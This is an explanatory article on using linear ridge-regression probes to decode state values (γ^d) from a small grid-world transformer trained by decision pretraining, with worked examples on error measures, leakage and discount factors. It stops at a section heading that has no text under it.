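# Linear probes for value functions in transformers that navigate grid worlds

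## Grid worlds, state values and the transformer that is probed

A linear probe, or linear decoder, is a tool for finding out what information a neural network carries. A researcher trains the network on a task, freezes it, and records the numbers it produces internally while it runs. She then fits a weighted sum of these numbers to a quantity of interest, such as the grammatical role of a word or the position of a piece on a board. If the weighted sum predicts the quantity well on new inputs, the internal numbers contain that quantity in an accessible form. This does not show that the network uses the quantity, which is usually harder to determine.

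In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards, value is roughly how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. Many standard algorithms store estimates of value and choose actions by comparing them. A network trained to act by another method may or may not do the same, and it could behave well either way. In *From memories to maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined one such network, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that finds a hidden goal on an unfamiliar 5×5 grid using only a record of earlier exploration. They had not trained it to estimate values, but they tested whether a linear decoder could find values in it.

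### States, rewards and values on a grid

A grid world is a board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which has four main parts: a set of states (here the squares), a set of actions (up, down, left, right and often "stay"), a transition rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward rule. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the grids discussed here, one square is the goal, and the agent receives a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The agent does not know in advance where the goal is.

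A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang define the value of a state under a policy in the usual way, as the expected sum of future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards are worth less than earlier ones. The state value V*(s) is the value of state s under the best possible policy, i.e. the discounted reward an agent collects from s if it acts optimally.

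On a grid with a single goal this definition collapses into something very simple. Let d be the action distance, the smallest number of moves from the agent's square to the goal. The best the agent can do is to take a shortest path, so its reward of 1 arrives after d steps and

V*(s) = γ^d.

Take a 5×5 grid without inner walls, put the goal in row 2, column 4, and set γ to 0.8. Without walls, the action distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the two squares. The square in row 2, column 3 lies next to the goal, so d = 1 and V* = 0.8. From row 4, column 2 the agent needs four moves, and V* = 0.8^4, or about 0.41. From the far corner in row 5, column 1 it needs six, and V* = 0.8^6, or about 0.26. The whole board looks like this:

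| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Row 2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 (goal) | 0.80 |
| Row 3 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Row 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Row 5 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Two features of this table matter for decoding it. First, each value away from the goal is 0.8 times the largest value among the neighbouring squares, so an algorithm can build the table outwards from the goal using only neighbouring values. Second, the values get closer together with distance from the goal. The value falls by 0.2 on the first step away from the goal, but by less than 0.07 between distances of five and six.

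The formula assumes that the agent receives the reward once, at the goal, and that the count stops there. Other common conventions give different numbers. Wang, Chandra and Zhang do not discount the reward for the first move, so if the reward comes with the move that reaches the goal, the value is γ^(d−1). If instead the agent can stay on the goal and collect 1 at every step forever, the value is γ^d + γ^(d+1) + γ^(d+2) + … = γ^d / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.8 this multiplies every entry in the table by five. With a limit of H steps, the sum becomes (γ^d − γ^H) / (1 − γ). All these values equal γ^d up to a constant factor and a constant shift, and a weighted sum with an intercept can absorb both. The convention still matters when errors are reported in absolute units, because an average error of 0.05 is 5% of the maximum on a scale that goes up to 1 but only 1% on a scale that goes up to 5.

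The value function also changes shape without discounting. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the Dark Room, a 10×10 grid, as a test bed. The agent can stay at the goal, receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, and has 100 steps per episode. In one variant the goal is in a corner and the highest possible total is 83. An 18-move walk from the opposite corner would give this total, with 17 unrewarded moves followed by 83 rewarded steps. Each extra square of distance lowers the total by exactly 1, so value falls linearly with distance, and the values of far squares do not bunch together. Fang and Rajan's agent also has a "stay" action, but their decoder's target is γ^d, which counts the reward only once.

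### What a transformer does with its input

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In a grid-world transformer like Fang and Rajan's, most tokens are context tokens, which each record one past transition: the agent's state, the action it took, the next state and the reward it received. One more token, the query token, holds the agent's current state, and the network outputs its choice of action at that token.

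The network first converts every token into a longer vector, and then passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. The attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. If h_i is the vector at token i, one attention head computes

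h_i ← h_i + Σ_j w_ij W_V h_j, with w_ij proportional to exp((W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √k),

where the W's are matrices that the network learns in training, k is the length of the vectors in the dot product, and the weights w_ij for each token i sum to 1. In words: token i compares itself with every other token j, and takes in most from those that match best. Several heads work side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that one head can e.g. match tokens by location while another picks out the rewarded transition. The vector that a layer produces at a given token is that token's activation at that layer, and it is to these activations that researchers fit linear decoders. (The literature on attention calls W_Q h the "query" and W_V h the "value". Neither has anything to do with query tokens or state values.)

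An attention mask blocks some of these exchanges by setting the weights w_ij to zero for chosen pairs of tokens. Language models use a causal mask, so each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The choice of mask determines where in the network a state's value could be encoded.

### Training on optimal actions alone

Fang and Rajan trained their network by decision pretraining, a method from Lee and colleagues. To make one training example, the researcher draws a random task (on a grid, a goal location) and collects a set D of transitions in it, for instance by letting an agent wander at random. The researcher then draws a query state independently of D and labels it with the optimal action a*. The transformer receives D and the query state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts its weights to minimise −log p(a*), a penalty that grows as the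 probability of the optimal action falls. Lee and colleagues sum this penalty over records of growing length, from the first transition up to all of D, so that the network must predict a* from little experience as well as from much.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the input changes when the network faces a new task. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* characterises it as performance that improves with the information in the context while the parameters stay the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) compares decision pretraining with behaviour cloning and algorithm distillation. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the policy that produced the data. Algorithm distillation trains it on the full history of another learner as that learner improves,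 so that the network learns how to improve. Decision pretraining doesn't need data from a good or improving policy, because the label supplies the correct action.

In the Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained a network on random walks of 100 steps, with 80 of the 100 squares as possible goals and the other 20 held back for testing. On the held-back goals, the random walks earned an average total reward of 1.1, while the trained network earned 61.5 when given those walks as context. When the context included a visit to the goal, the network took a direct path there.

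This procedure never uses a value as a training target. The network outputs a choice among actions, whereas the transformers studied in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) output value estimates. The labels need not involve values either. In the Dark Room, Lee and colleagues computed them with a simple rule that moves the agent up or down until it is level with the goal, then left or right. A network could reproduce all of these labels by working out the direction of the goal, without representing its distance. So if the activations do encode V*, the network was not directly trained to represent it.

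Lee and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions and with a small change to the training procedure, a network trained in this way acts as a posterior sampler. It behaves as though it drew one task at random from those that fit the record, weighted by their probability, and then acted optimally in that task. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, reached a similar result in a more general framework and bounded how far the trained network can deviate from this behaviour given a finite amount of data.

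Real networks seem to deviate noticeably from posterior sampling. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested decision-pretrained transformers on bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with unknown average rewards. A posterior sampler's choices depend only on certain summary statistics of the record. When the researchers altered the record without changing those statistics, the networks' action probabilities shifted systematically, even where their performance stayed close to that of a true posterior sampler. The result may not carry over to grid worlds, but it is a reason not to infer a network's computation from its training objective. Posterior sampling also describes only behaviour, so a network could match it with or without an internal value function.

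### Fang and Rajan's task and network

Each of Fang and Rajan's grid tasks has 25 states and five actions. Instead of coordinates, the network receives a random code of ten numbers for each state, which represents what the agent would see or smell on that square. Neighbouring squares have somewhat similar codes. The codes differ between environments and the goal varies by task, so the network cannot simply memorise during training which code belongs to which location. In a new environment, it has to work out the layout from the context by linking transitions that share a state and, perhaps, by using the similarity between neighbouring squares' codes.

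Each context token consists of 26 numbers: ten for the state, five for the action, ten for the next state and one for the reward. The query token holds the ten-number code of the current state, followed by 16 zeros. The transformer has three layers with four attention heads each, and its activations are 512 numbers long, so a linear decoder at the query token has 512 inputs after each layer.

Lee and colleagues put the query token first in the sequence, under a causal mask, so every context token can use information from it. Fang and Rajan put it last, and their mask stops the context tokens from using it. The activations at the context tokens are therefore the same wherever the agent stands. They may hold facts about the environment, such as the direction of the goal from the square where a given transition started, but nothing specific to the agent's current state. The network can represent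 a value as that of the agent's current state only at the query token, so that is the place to look for it. The computation at the context tokens prepares for every possible query, and the network then has three layers at the query token to turn the results into an action.

Fang and Rajan trained the network from five random seeds and with two settings of dropout (which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation), then analysed the run that performed best. This is a sensible way to get a competent network to study, but the detailed findings about its interior describe only one set of weights. Networks that reach the same accuracy from different random seeds can differ internally, and the best run may not be typical. They also used a second type of environment, a maze shaped like a branching tree.

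### How well it finds the goal

Once the context contains a single rewarded transition, the trained network's return on a new grid is close to the maximum, even though it has never encountered that combination of codes and goal before. This matches what Lee and colleagues saw in the Dark Room. The network's internals are interesting because one observation of a reward is enough for good decisions in many different squares, most of them not next to the goal.

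Fang and Rajan also tested whether the network could take shortcuts, meaning more direct routes to the goal than those walked during exploration. It took the shortcut in more than 60% of tests, against 2% for an agent that acts at random. It must therefore use some information about how the squares are positioned relative to one another, rather than only retracing recorded steps. That information could come from the codes, the recorded moves or regularities that all the training grids share (for example, a step left followed by a step right brings the agent back). But the network also failed many of the tests, so its information about the layout is either incomplete or not always used. In a related result, Lee and colleagues gave their network expert demonstrations of two tasks in a Dark Room variant, and it combined parts of the two into a path that solved a third.

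For comparison, Fang and Rajan ran two versions of Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Tabular Q-learning keeps these estimates in a table, and deep Q-learning has a neural network produce them. Both learned more slowly than the transformer. It is easy to see why in the tabular case. After each transition from s to s′ by action a, with reward r, the algorithm makes the update

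Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over all actions a′. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent reaches the goal for the first time. Only one entry changes, the one for the final move. On the next pass through the same path, the entry for the move before it changes as well, and so on, one step back per pass. A square six moves away learns of the reward on the sixth pass at the earliest. Moves that the agent never tried keep their starting values, so the table contains no basis for a shortcut.

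The comparison is not quite like for like, because the transformer has already been trained on a large number of grids and the Q-learners start from scratch. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which needed 100,000 steps of experience to learn a single Dark Room goal from scratch and had made no significant progress after 40 episodes. Such results establish that the transformer's adaptation in context does not resemble slow trial and error from a blank start. They do not show that it avoids using values, since a network could in principle compute good value estimates within one pass over its context, by a faster route than the one-step-at-a-time update.

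### Model-free and model-based learning

Q-learning is a model-free method. A model-free learner estimates how good states or actions are, adjusts these estimates based on rewards, and uses them to pick the best action without representing where that action leads. A model-based learner builds a map of the environment, which includes the state that follows from each state and action and the location of the reward. It uses this map to plan, for instance by searching for a path from the current square to the goal. When the environment changes, for example because a new wall blocks a corridor, a model-based learner only needs to correct its map, whereas a model-free learner has to relearn the values of all the squares behind the wall from new experience.

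The accounts imply different activations in Fang and Rajan's network. If the network is a model-free learner in context, its activations at the query token should encode the value of the current state or the values of the five actions there, since it would compare these to choose an action. For a linear decoder, the two possibilities are nearly the same in a grid with a "stay" action. Staying in any square other than the goal delays the reward by one step, so the value of "stay" there is γ times V*. A network that held accurate, linearly readable values for all five actions would therefore also hold V* in linearly readable form. If the network instead plans a route at decision time, its activations should contain traces of the squares between the agent and the goal, perhaps appearing in order from layer to layer.

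The predictions overlap because many planners also compute values. One of them, UCB-VI, estimates the transition rule from counts of observed transitions, then calculates values backwards from the last step of the episode, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Lin and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out a slightly softened version of UCB-VI in context. Such a transformer would be model-based but would still have values in its activations. Their construction uses 2H + 8 layers for episodes of H steps. Moving between opposite corners of a 5×5 grid takes eight steps, so the construction would need 24 layers, while Fang and Rajan's network has three. Constructions with fewer layers may well exist, so this does not rule out a planner of that sort, but a plain step-by-step sweep of values across the grid looks hard to fit into three layers.

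So if a decoder cannot find V* at the query token, that is some evidence against the model-free account, although a network might still store values in a form that a weighted sum misses. Finding V* there would fit the model-free account, but it would also fit certain kinds of planner, and it might fit a network that tracks only the distance to the goal.

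## How the linear decoder is trained and scored

To look for V* at the query token, Fang and Rajan ran the frozen network on 600 tasks and paired each activation with the correct value. Each task had its own state codes, goal and record of random exploration. They used 540 tasks to fit the decoder and the other 60 to test it. They skipped tasks whose record contains no reward, because the goal's location can't be determined from such a record.

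For each square visited during exploration in a task, the researchers present the same record followed by a query token for that square. They store the 512 numbers that each layer produces at that token. A task yields up to 25 rows of data per layer, so the 540 tasks yield at most 13,500 rows per layer. Each row's target, V* = γ^d, comes from the true layout of the grid, not from the network's output. The researchers treat each layer as a separate regression problem.

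### Ridge regression

Before fitting, Fang and Rajan standardise the activations: from each of the 512 numbers they subtract its mean and divide the result by its standard deviation. This puts all inputs on the same scale, which matters because the method penalises large weights, and an input that varies little would need a large weight to have any effect. They then choose the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

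Σ_i (y_i − b − w · z_i)² + λ Σ_j w_j²,

where z_i is the standardised activation in row i and y_i is its V*. The first sum is the squared prediction error. The second is the ridge penalty, whose strength λ the researcher sets. With λ = 0 this is ordinary linear regression, which copes badly with inputs that nearly duplicate each other: it can give one of them a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one, so that the difference between them fits noise. The penalty makes such solutions expensive.

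For example, suppose four squares lie one, two, three and four moves from the goal, γ = 0.8, and the activation consists of only two standardised numbers, z₁ and z₂.

| Moves to goal | z₁ | z₂ | V* | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 1 | Prediction, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.558 |
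| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.410 | 0.395 | 0.434 | 0.493 |

The intercept is the average value, 0.590. Because z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated here, we can compute each weight separately by multiplying its input by the value minus the average, summing over the four squares, and dividing by 4 + λ. The sums are 0.518 for z₁ and 0.262 for z₂. Without a penalty, the weights are therefore 0.130 and 0.066, and the prediction for the nearest square is 0.590 + 0.130 + 0.066 = 0.786. A penalty of 4 halves both weights and pulls all predictions towards the average. The penalty worsens the fit to these four squares, as it always does on training data, but the smaller weights may do better on new data.

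A penalty of 4 has a large effect with four rows but a negligible one with 13,500. With that many rows and uncorrelated inputs, even λ = 10,000 would shrink the weights only to 57% of their unpenalised size. Real activations are correlated, so some combinations of inputs hardly vary, and the penalty shrinks the weights on those combinations most. For a combination with a hundredth of the typical variance, λ = 10,000 shrinks the weight to about 1%, whereas λ = 1 leaves it almost unchanged. A strong penalty therefore restricts the decoder to the main patterns of variation in the activations, excluding fainter ones that it could use under a weak penalty.

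Fang and Rajan try ten penalties between 1 and 10,000 and choose among them by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the fitting data into five parts, fit the decoder on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. They then use the penalty with the best average R² in the decoder they test on the 60 remaining tasks. This is a common procedure. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which examines decoders for place and time in language models, also uses ridge regression and picks the penalty within the training set, from twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 in its basic setting. In its cross-validated analyses, it also computes the means and standard deviations for standardisation from the training folds alone, because computing them over all rows would let the test data influence the fit.

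### Angles, categories and context tokens

Plain regression does not suit angles, such as the direction from the agent to the goal. Angles of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but a regression that averaged them would predict 180°, the opposite direction. Fang and Rajan therefore decode the sine and cosine of the angle. For 350° and 10°, the sines average to 0 and the cosines to nearly 1, which gives the correct direction of 0°.

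For categories, the decoder is a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into a probability for each category. It is scored by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each category, averaged over the categories. If 80% of the rows belong to one of two categories, a decoder that always picks that category has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Decoders are also fit to the activations at context tokens. These activations contain no information about the current state, so the decoder has to predict something else, such as a property of the square where the recorded transition began. An exploring agent often crosses the same square several times, so rows from a single record can be nearly identical.

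### What the two error measures hide

The decoder's score comes in two forms. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the prediction ŷ and the true value y. R² compares the squared gaps with those left by a constant guess at the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)².

A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. R² can be negative on new data. In the example with four squares, the mean absolute error rises from 0.014 without a penalty to 0.027 at λ = 1 and 0.065 at λ = 4, while R² falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.74.

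A decoder's absolute error is hard to interpret without knowing the error of a constant guess. On a 5×5 grid without walls, with every pair of square and goal equally common and γ = 0.8, the best constant guess is off by 0.15 on average. At γ = 0.95 the values are closer together, and the best constant guess is off by only 0.06. A decoder with a mean absolute error of 0.05 therefore removes two thirds of the constant guess's error at γ = 0.8, but only about a seventh at γ = 0.95.

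R² corrects for the spread of the values, but it squares the errors, so positions near the goal, where values differ most, dominate it. Suppose a decoder is exactly right up to three moves from the goal and gives the same average value to every position farther away. On the grid just described, with γ = 0.8, 42% of all cases are more than three moves away, and the decoder cannot distinguish four moves from eight. Its R² is still 0.95, and its mean absolute error is 0.025. Neither number reveals this failure, but a plot of predicted against true values, or a separate error for each distance, would.

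Fang and Rajan report absolute error and r², but the notation r² is ambiguous because some researchers use it for the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which ignores errors of scale. In the example with four squares, the squared correlation stays at 0.99 for every λ, even when the penalty halves the weights and R² drops to 0.74. A high correlation shows that the activations order the squares by value, but not that the decoded numbers are right.

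The choice of measure can change which decoder looks best. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reads value estimates from the hidden states of the language model Qwen3-4B, and compares ridge regression with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that are more flexible decoders. The MLP with the lowest absolute error has an error of 0.117, against 0.124 for ridge regression, but ridge regression has the higher correlation, at 0.834 against 0.801.

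### Why the decoder is kept linear

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and trained it separately, so that the measurement could not affect the network. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

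A later layer cannot contain more information about an image than the image itself, but it can hold that information in a form that is easier to decode. Alain and Bengio used this distinction to explain why linear probes can do better on later layers. The layers gradually rearrange the information until a weighted sum can pick out the answer, and a linear probe measures how far this has gone. A decoder powerful enough to recognise images by itself would do well on the raw pixels, so its accuracy would show nothing about the layers.

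In the grid, too, the network's complete input determines V* when the record covers enough of the board, so a decoder able to run a shortest-path search could compute V* without any help from the transformer. The query token is a partial exception, because everything about the goal has to reach it from the context tokens. Finding the goal there would be informative even with a flexible decoder, but the decoder could still do the last part of the calculation itself.

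A made-up activation that holds four numbers, the row and column of the agent and the row and column of the goal, shows how much the choice of decoder matters. If every pair of square and goal is equally common, the best weighted sum of these numbers has an R² of exactly 0. (Mirroring the board reverses the columns without changing the values, so a weight on a column helps as often as it hurts, and the same is true for rows.) A decoder that can also use squares and products of the four numbers can compute the squared straight-line distance between agent and goal, which is enough for an R² of about 0.77 at γ = 0.8. The activation is the same in both cases, so the higher R² comes from the decoder combining the two positions.

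If the network had one unit for each possible position of the agent and one for each possible position of the goal, a weighted sum of those units could predict higher values when the agent or the goal is near the center, but its R² would still be only about 0.11. A linear decoder that predicts V* well from activations must therefore draw on units that already combine the agent's position with the goal's, which is the strongest reason for using one here. Accurate predictions don't show that training produced this combination, since layers with random weights also mix their inputs. Testing that requires a comparison with an untrained network.

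*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives linear probes differently, by requiring that a family of probes have limited capacity and that its results not depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both requirements, and linear probes are the degree-1 case. On a task about agreement between words, a restricted degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on AUROC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive cases above negative ones. The restriction is needed in practice because a full degree-2 probe on 512 numbers has 131,841 coefficients, about ten times the number of rows that Fang and Rajan had for fitting.

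In other studies, nonlinear probes have made less difference. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested probes for direction and angle in language and vision-language models, and found that MLPs raised accuracy but didn't change the conclusions. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that nonlinear decoders for place and time add little to linear ones. *World Properties without World Models* re-examines their decoders.

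Even a linear decoder can have more capacity than it needs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared probes by selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on random ones. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective. But when fitted by default to a few hundred dimensions, all the probes had far more capacity than they needed, and the researchers could constrain them heavily with little loss of accuracy. Fang and Rajan's decoder also has excess capacity, with 512 weights and 540 environments, and the ridge penalty is its main safeguard. Hewitt and Liang also found that MLPs were more accurate than linear probes on the hardest of their tasks, so a linear decoder that fails may have missed information stored in another form.

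### What "held out" means here

Fang and Rajan describe their test environments as held out, but they were held out only from the decoder. The decoder was never fitted on the 60 test tasks, whereas the grid tasks came from the transformer's training set. Fang and Rajan used that set because 21 of the 25 squares serve as goals in it. The two sets kept back from training have only two goals each, which would give a decoder very few different value maps to learn from.

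The score covers only the kind of task the network has practised, in the same environments. Activations may be better organised there than on new grids, in which case the score would overstate how well values can be decoded on an unfamiliar task. The network's nearly optimal return on new grids suggests that the difference is not large. But good behaviour only requires the right action, so the decoded values could become much less accurate while the agent still chose every move correctly. The four remaining goals are too few to fit a decoder, but they would be enough to test one fitted on the other 21.

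The same goals also appear in both the decoder's fitting tasks and its test tasks. With 540 tasks and 21 goals, each goal occurs in about 26 fitting tasks and, if the draw is even, about three test tasks. There are only 525 combinations of goal and square, so a typical combination in the test data has already occurred many times in the fitting data, though with different state codes. This matters if the network places every new grid in one common layout, and Fang and Rajan show that states and goals are aligned across environments. If the activations marked each combination with a distinct pattern unrelated to value, a decoder with 512 weights could come close to assigning each of the 525 combinations its own number, and it would score well on the test tasks. An easy way to check for this is to fit the decoder on tasks with, for example, 17 of the goals and test it on tasks with the other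 four. A decoder that had only stored combinations would fail on those four goals.

Using only visited squares as queries also narrows the test. The squares visited in a random walk form a connected patch that includes the goal, since the record contains a reward. The omitted squares are therefore probably farther from the goal on average. They are also harder for the network, which would have to infer their positions from how similar their codes are to those of other squares. The score is therefore likely to be better than it would be for the whole board. The omitted squares are also where a model-free learner and a model-based one differ most, since only a map could yield a value for a square the agent never entered.

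The 13,500 rows are not independent, because all rows from one environment share a record, a goal and a set of codes. If the cross-validation folds are split by row rather than by environment, a decoder fitted on four folds is scored on rows closely related to those it was fitted on. Fang and Rajan mention "shuffled splits" but do not say that they grouped the folds by environment.

Such leaks can raise or lower a score. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. They succeeded 66.9% of the time when some groups of related items crossed the split, and 62.7% after he removed those items. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found the opposite effect with pairs of near-copies that had opposite labels. One layer's accuracy was 24%, far below chance, when a random split separated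 the pairs, and 56% when he kept them together. Rows from the same grid environment are closer to Kirin's case, because neighbouring squares have similar values. More flexible decoders may also benefit more from leaks. In *Refnd* (2026), which deals with overlap in datasets of related sequences, an MLP's lead over a linear model shrank from 0.065 to 0.022 in correlation once the split limited the overlap.

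Leaky folds probably do little damage for the grid. The 60 test tasks are separate from the fitting tasks, so the leak can affect only the choice of penalty. It would tend to make the chosen penalty too weak, because details peculiar to one environment help to predict other rows from it. Those details are useless in a new environment, so the leak would, if anything, lower the test score. Recognising the environment would also do little to improve predictions. On the example grid with γ = 0.8, the average value ranges from 0.45 for a goal in the corner to 0.60 for one in the centre, and differences between goals account for about 5% of the variance.

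Dependence between rows more clearly affects the precision of the score. The test set has up to 1,500 rows but only 60 environments. If we assume, for illustration, that errors within an environment have a correlation of 0.2, then 1,500 rows carry about as much information as 260 independent ones. Small differences in R² between layers, or between two decoded quantities, could therefore be chance even when they look reliable under the assumption that all rows are independent. Kirin dealt with the same problem by resampling whole questions to compute his confidence intervals, and on the grid one would resample whole environments.

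## How accurately values are decoded on the grid and in a tree maze

The researcher chooses the discount factor γ in the target V* = γ^d, because the network's training doesn't determine it. With a single goal, the shortest path is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1, so the optimal actions that Fang and Rajan used as labels would be the same at any of these values. They fitted decoders at different values of γ, and the scores depend strongly on γ.

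On the grid, the mean absolute error was lowest at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.8 it was higher, but still only 0.04 in the last of the three layers. Fang and Rajan give the lower error at γ = 0.4 little weight, because values that fall off so steeply are useless for guiding an agent more than about two steps from the goal.

### An error of 0.04 on the grid

To judge these errors, we need the error of a constant guess, which we can calculate from the board's layout alone. We calculated all baselines in this section this way; Fang and Rajan do not report them. A 5×5 board without walls has 625 pairs of agent square and goal square. The two squares coincide in 25 pairs and are one move apart in 80, two in 124, three in 136, four in 120, and five to eight in the remaining 140.

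The constant guess with the smallest mean absolute error is the median, which here is the value at three moves (0.512 at γ = 0.8 and 0.064 at γ = 0.4). Always guessing the median gives a baseline error of 0.151 at γ = 0.8 and 0.120 at γ = 0.4. A decoder with an error of 0.04 at γ = 0.8 has about a quarter of the baseline error, and a decoder at γ = 0.4 would need an error of 0.032 to match that ratio. Raw errors at different discount factors are therefore not comparable, because an error that is a fifth lower at γ = 0.4 is no improvement relative to the baseline.

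The baseline also depends on which squares the test includes. Without the 25 pairs in which the agent stands on the goal, it falls to 0.137 at γ = 0.8 and to 0.086 at γ = 0.4. The goal has a larger effect at γ = 0.4 because its value of 1 is far from the values of all other squares. The goal is also easy to decode, because the network should choose "stay" there and move everywhere else, so its last layer has to distinguish the goal from other squares anyway. A decoder that identified the goal and predicted the median for all other squares would remove 31% of the baseline error at γ = 0.4, but only 13% at γ = 0.8.

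The reported average error of 0.04 is compatible with a smooth gradient of value across most of the board, and equally with one that ends two or three moves from the goal. If every prediction were off by exactly 0.04, we could still read off the exact number of moves to the goal from up to four moves away, because the prediction would be closer to the right value than to the value of any other distance. Beyond that, neighbouring values are too close together. A decoder that is exact near the goal and gives one constant value everywhere else could have a similar average error. The error would be 0.049 if the decoder were exact up to two moves away and 0.024 if it were exact up to three, and the reported score lies between these two.

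The grid score shows that a weighted sum can extract much more information about V* from the last layer than a constant guess provides. Of the 625 pairs, 58% are at most three moves apart, so the score shows little about distant squares. It also doesn't show that the decoder follows the number of moves rather than something similar, such as the straight-line distance. Fang and Rajan ran a control for straight-line distance.

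### Why a steep discount gives little guidance

An agent that navigates by values compares the squares it can reach and moves to the one with the highest value. On an open grid, a move from distance d leads to distance d − 1 or d + 1, unless the agent bumps into the edge. The difference in value between a step towards the goal and a step away is

γ^(d−1) − γ^(d+1) = γ^(d−1) (1 − γ²).

A wrong step costs two moves, one to make it and one to undo it, hence the factor γ².

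| Moves to goal | Difference at γ = 0.8 | Difference at γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.094 | 0.003 |
| 10 (tree maze only) | 0.048 | 0.0002 |

Up to two moves from the goal, the difference in value between good and bad steps is larger at γ = 0.4 than at γ = 0.8. From three moves on it is smaller, and at seven moves it is less than a twentieth as large. This fits Fang and Rajan's remark about two steps.

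Values at γ = 0.4 are useless for navigation only if they contain errors. With exact values, an agent could find its way from any square, because γ^d always falls as the distance d to the goal grows. *RewardFlow* (2026), which derives rewards for single actions from distances in a graph of sampled states, relies on this property. It uses the sign of the difference between two values to determine which state is closer to the goal, however small the difference is. A decoder's predictions, though, are never exact. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the decoder can rank two values in the wrong order only when they differ by less than 2ε. With ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.8, a step towards the goal would rank above a step away on every square of the 5×5 board. With the same ε and γ = 0.4, this would be certain only up to three moves from the goal. For it to be certain at seven moves, ε would have to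 be below 0.002.

Low discount factors cause a related problem when an agent learns a value function whose parameters are shared between states. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, where moving left was always best. They estimated values as weighted sums of features that each covered one, two, three or five neighbouring states, and designed the features so that they could represent every possible value function exactly. With features of width one, which amount to a table, the agent learned the right policy at all discount factors. With wider features, its final performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a threshold, which was higher for wider features.

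Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that low discount factors make learning harder because the differences in value between actions become more unequal across states, not because they become too small. Multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the differences 100 times larger, changed almost nothing. Adding 100 to all values, which makes the differences tiny relative to the values, also had no significant effect. They measure the inequality by the standard deviation of the logarithm of the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. On a board with one goal, the action gap shrinks in proportion to γ^d, so its logarithm is linear in d with slope log γ. By this measure, the gaps are about four times as unequal at γ = 0.4 as at γ = 0.8.

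A linear decoder also shares its weights between all squares, and because it minimises squared error, it favours the large differences near the goal. In the chain experiments, the agent learns gradually from its own estimates, whereas ridge regression solves for the weights in one step from correct targets, but the parallel still suggests a similar remedy. Van Seijen and colleagues had the agent learn a logarithm of the value, which makes the differences nearly equal, and low discount factors then worked much better. For the decoder, the logarithm of V* is d · log γ, so fitting it would mean decoding the action distance. The choice of γ would then no longer affect R², and confusing six moves with seven would count as much as confusing one with two.

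### What an average error says about choosing moves

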